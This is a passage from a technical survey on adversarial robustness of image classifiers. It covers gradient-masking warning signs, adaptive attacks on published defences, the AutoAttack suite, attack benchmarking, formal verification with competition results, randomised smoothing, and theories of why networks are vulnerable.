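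- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Each contradicts something that must be true if the attack is working properly. For example, a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack, so a white-box attack should be at least as effective. The designers of thermometer encoding had published results that contradict this. Adversarial images made on another network lowered their model's accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%.

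The third sign appeared in a 2019 defence that combines several networks through an error-correcting code. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every picture the same uniform grey, so a classifier can't tell ten classes apart and its accuracy should fall to 10% or less. The designers had taken the steep fall in accuracy as evidence that their gradients were sound.

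Other researchers began to use the list as a test, and concluded that a defence with none of the five signs was not masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and learns during training how much to add. According to the paper that introduced it, this defence shows none of the signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4/255, and attacked them with ten-step PGD.

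| Network | Clean accuracy | Plain PGD | PGD with gradients averaged over 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | not needed |
| With noise in the weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise appeared to add 10 points of robustness but actually reduced it by 6. It probably also weakened the attack used in training, which would explain why the noisy network did better on clean images and worse under a proper attack. Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the claim that the defence passes the checklist, and did not report repeating the checks on their own networks. Even so, the result fits Athalye and colleagues' warning that their checklist might not cover every case. Finding none of the five warning signs is only weak evidence for a robustness figure, although finding one is a good reason to distrust it.

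### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete, with full knowledge of how that defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any researchers tested their defences this way in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. Most of these defences had already been through some adaptive testing, but the new attacks broke all thirteen, lowering accuracy substantially below the claim in every case and to that of an unprotected model in most.

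The table gives six of the defences and the change that made each attack work.

| Defence | Before | After | What the attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | Gradients averaged over 20,000 nearby points |
| The Odds are Odd, a detector | Detects 71.4% of attacks | Detects none | Scores copied from a real image of another class |
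| Generative classifier with a detector | Resists standard attacks | Fails on every CIFAR-10 image | Internal features copied from another class |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 pixels fools it | A gradient through the compression step |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% accuracy | Under 0.5% | A loss that aims at each class's target point |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | Under 5% | Removing two steps that caused rounding errors, and a new loss |

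The k-winners-take-all defence disrupts gradients by design. It keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so changing an input by a fraction of 0.1% can switch different units on and make the scores jump. PGD found adversarial examples only by luck. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million forward and backward passes for one image. The defence had slowed the search without removing the adversarial examples, which Athalye and colleagues had already argued doesn't count as robustness.

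The Odds are Odd adds random noise to an image and checks how much the class scores change. Adversarial examples from standard attacks stand out in one of two ways. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the network becomes abnormally confident in the wrong class. A minimum-norm attack stops just over the boundary, so a little noise often changes the label back. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both by choosing an unaltered image of another class, x_t, and using PGD to solve

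minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂² within the budget

where z gives the logits. The altered image then has the same scores as an ordinary picture of the wrong class, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. Averaging the same objective over random noise brought this down to zero, below the rate at which it flags innocent images. The defence's designers had also averaged over noise, but they had kept PGD's usual loss, which still produced overconfident examples.

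The generative classifier combined three networks, four scoring terms and random sampling. Only one of the four terms made much difference to the predicted class, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked that one. They also noticed that, because of its random sampling, the classifier got the same unaltered image wrong 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit a picture repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

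These attacks use existing techniques, and most are simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The difficulty was finding which part of each defence to attack. Copying another image's scores would not have fixed the rounding errors in the error-correcting code, and averaging 20,000 gradients would have been unnecessary against the sparse Fourier transform, where an ordinary attack worked once it included the compression step. Designers often made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, a claim that researchers are now testing with AI agents that write them.

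*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that defences keep being proposed and broken, although its most recent example is the thirteen defences from 2020. It finds that no current defence is scalable, provable and robust in practice against the attacks that matter for deployed systems. Even adversarial training, which has survived adaptive attacks, protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training.

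### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Designing an attack for each defence takes expert time, and published robustness figures were hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and settings. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in 2020 as a minimum test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and the tester supplies only the model, the images, the norm and the maximum perturbation size.

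Two of the four use Auto-PGD, which replaces PGD's fixed step size with a rule:

1. Start with a step size of twice the budget, which is 16 brightness levels for a budget of 8.
2. At each step, work out where PGD would go next. Move three quarters of the way there and add a quarter of the previous move.
3. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged.
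4. After halving, return to the best point found so far.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At least 15 of the 19 steps between the first two checkpoints must raise the loss for the step size to stay the same. The long first stretch lets the attack explore the whole permitted region with large steps, and the later, shorter stretches let it refine the best point.

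The second change is to the loss. The gradient of cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, over all classes i other than y

where p stands for the probabilities and z for the logits. If a network gives three classes logits of 3, 1 and 0, the correct class has a probability of 0.84 and the first factor is −0.16. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every prediction the same but rounds all the factors to zero, as happened with defensive distillation.

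Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give a loss of −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = −0.67, and so do logits of 300, 100 and 0. If the divisor were the gap between the top two logits, the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%, while a targeted version with the DLR loss reduced it to 41.2%.

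Changing the loss function lowered accuracy more than changing the step-size rule. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0%. With the DLR loss, they reduced it to 50.5% and 48.5%, respectively.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in this order:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, once.
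2. Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, for the same number of target classes. This is a minimum-norm attack. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary between two classes as flat and jumps to it, but it then steps back towards the original image and tries again to get closer.
4. Square Attack, the random search described earlier, with up to 5,000 queries.

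An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. One network from 2019 had accuracies of 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% against the individual attacks, but only 29.4% of images withstood all four, compared with the 58.6% its designers had reported.

### What the suite costs and what it found

Each gradient attack takes 100 steps per run. If a FAB step, like an Auto-PGD step, takes one forward and one backward pass, an image that survives the whole suite needs the following number of passes.

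| Attack | Runs | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 | 900 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 19 runs and one random search | 6,900 | 1,900 |

That makes 8,800 passes per surviving image. Some FAB implementations use two backward passes per step, which would bring the total to 9,700. If half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survive, the suite runs at least 44 million passes on them, compared with 400,000 for twenty-step PGD on all 10,000 images.

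A developer who wants quick feedback can run only part of the suite. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the targeted DLR attack alone gave a robust accuracy within a quarter of a percentage point of the full suite's. This shortcut is risky on an unfamiliar defence. The same attack's figure was 4 points too high in the 2019 example above and 14 points too high on k-winners-take-all.

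Croce and Hein tested 49 models from recent papers that always give the same output for the same image. AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them. The median drop was about 4 percentage points, but 13 models dropped by more than 10 points, including 8 that dropped by more than 30. The largest drop was from 64.25% to zero, for a handwritten-digit classifier. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which the model's designers had measured using PGD with 180 restarts.

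These results suggest that the small and large drops had different causes. Most adversarially trained networks lost a few points because their designers had stopped the attack too early or used a weaker loss function. The models that lost 30 points or more had mostly been reported as more robust than ordinary adversarial training makes a network, or had not used adversarial training. Nearly all of them turned out to be much less robust than networks with ordinary adversarial training.

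### What a fixed suite misses

A randomised defence needs a different version of the suite. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every Auto-PGD step and evaluated each Square Attack change by averaging 20 passes through the model. They dropped FAB because its examples lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness moves them back across it. They tested six randomised models, three of them at two perturbation budgets. In all nine cases they measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported, by more than 10 points in seven of them. A tester who runs the standard version by mistake may repeat the error that made random resizing look robust.

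Defences that adapt to each input, as Defense-GAN does with its clean-up loop, pose a similar problem. AutoAttack's gradient attacks differentiate through the whole program, including the loop, so their gradients can vanish. The evaluator has to notice the loop and write a replacement for the backward pass. Square Attack needs no gradient, but each of its 5,000 queries has to run the whole loop.

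A score also covers only one norm and one budget, so it gives no warning about printed patches or other changes outside that budget.

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack's code, so anyone designing a defence can test it repeatedly and keep the version of the defence that scores best. The more often they do this, the more likely they are to produce a model that defeats these four attacks in particular. AutoAttack's settings existed before the defence, so it isn't an adaptive attack by Athalye and colleagues' definition.

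AutoAttack showed that two defences from Tramèr and colleagues' list were weak, but it overestimated the accuracy of one. It reduced the Max-Mahalanobis network's accuracy to zero, and a custom attack had already reduced it to under 0.5%. AutoAttack left a k-winners-take-all network with 18.5% accuracy, far below the 52.4% its designers reported, but a custom attack reduced a smaller network with the same defence to almost zero. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, the larger network's accuracy fell to about 8%.

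### Testing the attacks

AttackBench instead holds the models fixed and ranks the attacks. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 gradient attacks on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. To include fixed-budget attacks, they ran each one at ten budgets, using the results to narrow the search for the smallest budget that worked.

Their score, as mentioned earlier, measures each attack against the smallest perturbations that any of the attacks found. To calculate it, they plotted accuracy against perturbation size and compared the area under each attack's curve with the area under the curve for these best results:

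optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the perturbation size at which the best results bring accuracy to zero, and A and A* are the areas for the attack and for the best results. Suppose two images are both correctly classified and have best distances of 2 and 4. Then ε₀ is 4 and A* is 3, the average of the two distances. An attack that finds distances of 3 and 4 has an area of 3.5, so its optimality is (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 3), or 50%. An attack's overall score is its average optimality across the networks.

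One very robust image can raise every attack's score. If a third image had a distance of 10 for both the attack and the best result, the same attack would score 93%. The order of attacks on a given network is therefore more informative than the gaps between their scores. The scores also depend on which attacks are compared, and adding a better attack later would lower them.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short follow-up, names four attacks that did consistently well: σ-zero for ℓ0, DDN for ℓ2, Auto-PGD, and PDPGD, which treats the loss and perturbation size as two linked optimisation problems. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. The table compares some of them with faster alternatives on ImageNet.

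| Norm | Attack | Success rate | Optimality | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Auto-PGD | 100% | 98.0% | 1,086 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 100% | 97.3% | 339 |
| ℓ1 | EAD | 100% | 90.7% | 78 |
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 100% | 99.8% | 345 |
| ℓ0 | VFGA | 63.6% | 71.2% | 76 |

For ℓ1, PDPGD is a better choice than Auto-PGD because it takes less than a third of the time and scores less than a point lower. EAD is even faster and reasonably accurate. VFGA saves time by stopping early. It succeeded on 94.4% of CIFAR-10 images but failed on more than a third of ImageNet images, even though the success rate counts perturbations of any size. This is the third warning sign, and here the problem is the attack, because the other attacks succeeded on the same networks.

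The choice of software can matter more than the choice of algorithm. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD's original code scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The original ran with cross-entropy loss, and AdvLib used the DLR loss by default.

Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors. One library's DeepFool crashed on certain class labels, and another's ℓ0 version of FMN crashed while limiting the perturbation. Crashes are easy to notice, but a poor default setting produces a plausible robustness figure that is too high, and the tester may discover the problem only by running a second implementation on the same images.

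## 2017–2026: Proving that no adversarial example exists

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A verifier is a program that tries to prove, one image at a time, that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's output. The share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust is called the certified accuracy, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

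Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for a convolutional network trained to be easy to verify. It classified 83.54% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 66.04% of the images safe and timed out after 1,000 seconds on each of another 6.58%. If no run failed for any other reason, the network misclassifies the rest, either unaltered or after a permitted change, so its robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%.

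For a wider version of the same network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The wider network may be more robust, but a developer who compared only the certified accuracies would choose the narrower one.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

A ReLU unit is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting zero. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can decide whether any permitted input produces a wrong answer. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete when the states are not fixed, which is why exact robust accuracy is so hard to compute.

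Their verifier, Reluplex, puts off splitting into cases for as long as it can:

1. Write the network as linear equations, with separate variables for each ReLU's input and output.
2. Use simplex steps to look for values that satisfy the equations and give a wrong answer. For now, allow a ReLU's output to disagree with its input.
3. Correct any ReLU that disagrees, then repair whatever the correction upset elsewhere.
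4. If the same ReLU has needed five corrections, split the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive.
5. Stop with a counterexample if everything fits, or with a proof if every case ends in a contradiction.

Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the states of all the others. They tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and only five inputs. For one input point, proving robustness took 6 seconds at a budget of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and about four hours at 0.1. Larger budgets took longer because they leave more ReLUs that could be in either state. At another point, Reluplex found an adversarial example within a budget of 0.05 in 24 seconds.

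### Bounds worked by hand

A faster approach is to calculate a range that must contain the output. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)

m = 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂

Here m is the margin, the correct class's score minus the wrong one's. The original input is 0 and the budget is 1, so x can be anything from −1 to 1. The verifier has to prove that m stays above zero over this whole range. The true minimum of m is 0.1, at x = 0.5.

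Interval bounds track the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The worst combination is h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, which gives m ≥ −0.4, too weak a bound to prove that no adversarial example exists. That combination is impossible, because h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ is then 0.5. Interval bounds still include it because they treat the neurons separately.

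Linear bounds keep track of x. If a ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

To find a lower bound on m, the verifier uses the upper line for h₁, which is (x + 1)/2, and the lower line for h₂:

m ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + 2α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0, the worst case is x = 1 and the bound is −0.4 again. With α = 0.25, the terms in x cancel and the bound improves to −0.15. The bound is still negative, so it doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists.

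The verifier can now split on h₁:

- If x is negative, both neurons output 0 and m is 0.6.
- If x is zero or more, h₁ equals x exactly, so m ≥ 0.6 − x + 2α(x − 0.5). With α = 0.5, this is 0.1 for every x.

Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete after one split.

### Branch and bound

α,β-CROWN repeats this procedure on a large scale. It calculates linear bounds for the whole network, and uses gradient steps to find good values of α. If the bound is still negative, it picks a ReLU that could be in either state, splits on it, and bounds the two cases separately. It continues until every case has a positive bound, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

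In the example, splitting on h₁ limited x to one side of zero. In a deep network, the split imposes a condition on a neuron far from the input, such as z ≥ 0, which ordinary bound propagation can't use. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this by subtracting βz from the expression being bounded, where β is zero or more. Since z isn't negative, the subtraction can't raise the expression, so any lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the original. The verifier then adjusts β to make the bound as high as possible. Graphics processors can bound many cases at once this way. On robustness tests, the method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver.

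### Why verifiers attack first

A single adversarial example makes it impossible to prove that none exists, so most verifiers look for one first. If an image has one, a few seconds of PGD can find it and spare the verifier a long proof attempt that would fail. Proof attempts take far more computation than PGD. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 runs on the six networks in their hardest set reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, which adds up to about 35 days of computing.

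SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, runs PGD and then tries linear bounds, without using branch and bound. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. On 60 problems from the hardest set, it found 11 counterexamples, as many as any other tool, but no proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 27 proofs. Branch and bound is therefore mainly useful for images that the attack fails to break.

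### What verifiers can handle

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reported that verifiers either worked only on small networks or gave approximate answers. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first out of 13 tools. The table gives some of its results.

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
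|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of about two minutes per problem. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of more than two and a half hours per network to check one of the ACAS Xu properties, and it timed out on four of the 45 networks.

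The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. The competition's largest network has 138 million, but in some of its problems only one pixel can change. When the whole image can change, the perturbation budgets are small. Two transformer image classifiers, with about 70,000 parameters each, had a budget of 1/255. The hardest set used 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for a reduced version of ImageNet. The designers of several sets removed problems that simple bounds could solve, so the share of problems solved is not a certified accuracy.

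### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

Ladner and colleagues describe the two networks in the hardest set as state of the art. The better one had a certified accuracy of 35.49% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. At the same budget, Bartoldson and colleagues' network had an accuracy of about 74% under AutoAttack.

Weak proofs explain little of this gap. α,β-CROWN timed out on only 1.34% of the images for the certified network, so that network's true robust accuracy can't be much above 36.8%. The certified network classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. The network that scored 74% resists known attacks better, though that score is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

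The training method probably accounts for most of the difference. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks to keep their worst-case loss low according to interval bounds. These bounds are loose on most networks, but training can make them tight by ruling out many networks that are accurate but hard to bound. The networks in the hardest set come from a later version of this method. A developer therefore must choose between a network with a guarantee on about a third of images and one that seems to resist attack on about three quarters but has no guarantee on any.

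### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network's layers at all. They built a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. The noise has standard deviation σ. If the network gives the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R can change the result, where

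R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues derived the formula for two classes by finding the network that would lose the most votes when an attacker shifts the image by δ. This worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. Its probability of returning the top label falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other network with the same p_A returns the top label with at least this probability after the shift, so the guarantee holds regardless of the network's design.

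In practice, the tester can't calculate p_A exactly and has to estimate it. Suppose a first batch of 100 noisy copies suggests "cat", and the network then labels 900 of 1,000 new copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least about 0.87, so p_B is at most about 0.13 and R is about 0.56. This takes 1,100 forward passes and no backward passes. At that confidence level, about ten in 10,000 certificates could be false.

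The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the radius is only about 1.2. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to about 1.9, but the test then takes more than ten times as many passes per image as AutoAttack. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system has to run the network many times for every image.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%. No other method at the time could certify networks on full-sized ImageNet images.

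### What a certificate leaves out

Like an AutoAttack score, a certificate covers only one norm and one budget. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture equally can move each by only a third of a brightness level before exceeding an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A certificate at that radius therefore doesn't rule out even a small ℓ∞ attack. A certificate also shows only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct.

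Verifiers may contain errors. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, and one for α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for the second-place tool, Vibecheck, which its developers created with an AI coding tool. But these counts can miss false proofs, because the judges usually don't know the right answer and reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs even though it only samples the network's outputs, and its developer acknowledges that sampling proves nothing. Some of the competition's problems therefore contain known counterexamples that are hard for PGD to find, to catch verifiers that claim false proofs. The organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that another program can check.

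Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step and may round differently on different hardware. Rounding could therefore reverse the order of two classes even if a proof shows that the correct one leads by at least a billionth of a point. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on the accumulated error did not guarantee a correct proof. The 2026 judges ran every counterexample on one fixed software version, which made borderline results repeatable but did not show whether the same network would behave the same way on other software or hardware.

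## 2018–2025: Why networks are vulnerable

By 2018, attackers could fool almost any image classifier, but researchers still disagreed about why. Sotoudeh and Thakur later found that networks don't behave almost linearly around each image, which contradicts an assumption of the theory that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In newer theories, the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional space, the training data or the way networks store what they learn. A complete theory would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks and why people are so much harder to fool.

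### Rare errors that are close to everything

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial problem in which the correct answer is always known. Each input is a list of 500 numbers that gives a point on one of two spheres with the same centre. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one the point is on. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

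They then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after each step. This keeps the point on its sphere, so the correct answer can't change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Errors can be this rare and this close because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever point is the pole. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose a classifier's errors fill a cap around one pole that covers 1% of the surface. Only 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap begins at a height of about 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.104. A typical point has a height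 near zero, so it is only about 0.104 from an error. On a circle of radius 1, errors could fill 1% of the circumference and still be more than one unit from a typical point.

A cap is the arrangement that keeps the errors as far as possible from everything else. If a classifier gets a share μ of the sphere wrong, this gives

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations. To double the distance from 0.104 to 0.208, the classifier has to reduce its error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

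The bound applies to any classifier. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights, and found distances close to the bound whenever the error rate was high enough to measure. So on this problem, the only way to make a classifier much more robust is to make it more accurate. The first network fell slightly short of the bound, with its nearest errors 0.18 away on average. It made no errors on 10 million inner points, so its error rate is almost certainly below 3 in 10 million, and for error rates that low the bound is at least 0.22.

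The bound doesn't explain why the networks make any errors at all, since measuring a point's length would classify it perfectly. A simpler network in the same experiments suggests an answer. Its decision boundary has the form

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z values are the input's coordinates after a rotation. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 α values lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the values were outside this range, but those that were too high and those that were too low offset each other on random points. The network made no errors on 20 million of them. When it had an unlimited supply of new training points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. But when Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect boundary and continued training, adversarial examples returned after 1,000 steps.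 Training lowers the average loss, and here it did so while the worst loss rose.

Robustness also depends on the classification method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust classifier for the spheres that links any two points less than about √2 apart. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, so they are linked, while those on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart and stay isolated. A small perturbation doesn't change this. Copying the label of the nearest known point fails, because a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to points on the inner sphere (about 1.64) than to other points on the outer sphere.

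Photographs and handwritten digits are not spread evenly like points on a sphere. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covers 1% of the data but is 6.59 away from an average digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so as far as geometry is concerned, it could be about five times as robust. Adversarial training is further evidence against applying the spheres rule to images, because it makes networks more robust even though they make more errors on unaltered images.

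### Too few examples

The simple network on the spheres no longer had adversarial examples when it was trained on enough data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that a classifier can need many more training examples to be robust than to be accurate.

A simple example has two classes of inputs with 10,000 values each. In the first class, each value averages +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern, and the second class has the opposite pattern. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 is added to each value, so no single value is enough to identify the class reliably. The learner reverses the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The table shows how well the classifier works when an attacker can change each value by up to 0.5.

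| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | about 99.5% |

When a classifier is trained on one example, each weight is mostly noise. On a new input, the noisy parts of the weights push the score in random directions and mostly cancel out, while the pattern adds up to an average lead of 10,000 points for the correct class. But an attacker moves every input value against the sign of its weight, so the noisy parts all push the score toward the wrong class. This can shift the score by about 20,000 points, twice the lead. Averaging more examples removes the noise from the weights, which takes away most of the attacker's ability to shift the score.

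Schmidt and colleagues proved the general result for d input values when the noise has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4). One example is then enough for 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy under all but the smallest budgets, a number of examples proportional to

ε²√d

is enough. At the upper end of this noise range, no learning method can do much better than guessing if the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d / log d. The limit comes from missing information, so neither a better network nor a better training method can get around it. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, and in this model that means about seven times as many examples.

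The result assumes bell-shaped noise and an ℓ∞ budget, and a different kind of data can remove the problem. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for a robust classifier. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits a network needed to become robust. The same layer made no real difference on CIFAR-10.

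Experiments on photographs broadly agree with the theory. Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on almost all its training images but on only 47% of test images. On a dataset of more than 600,000 house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. The later gains from synthetic images also fit the theory. But nobody knows how many photographs the theory would require, because photographs don't follow either model. The best CIFAR-10 networks of 2023 still misclassified more than a quarter of test images under attack, even after training with 50 million synthetic images.

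### Too few parameters

A robust network also has to be smooth, meaning a small change in its input can't change its output much. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. If a network's output has to change by 1 to produce an error and its Lipschitz constant is 10, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.1.

A model can usually fit n training labels exactly if it has about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of input values. With p parameters, the Lipschitz constant is at least a fixed number times

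√(nd/p)

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. A network with 10 million parameters therefore has a lower bound of 3.9 times the fixed number, and quadrupling the number of parameters would halve the bound.

The law assumes that the network's output varies smoothly with its weights, that the weights are not enormous, and that the data satisfy isoperimetry, the geometric property that puts errors close to most points on the spheres. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for data without this property, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews later versions of the law, including one that covers common classification losses and one that needs few assumptions about the data. The latter gives a lower bound proportional to n^(1/d), which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and so hardly limits a network.

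Even where the law applies, it only rules out smooth fits by small networks and doesn't guarantee that training will make a large network smooth. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a wide network had almost no robust accuracy after ordinary training, while even a narrow one became fairly robust with PGD training.

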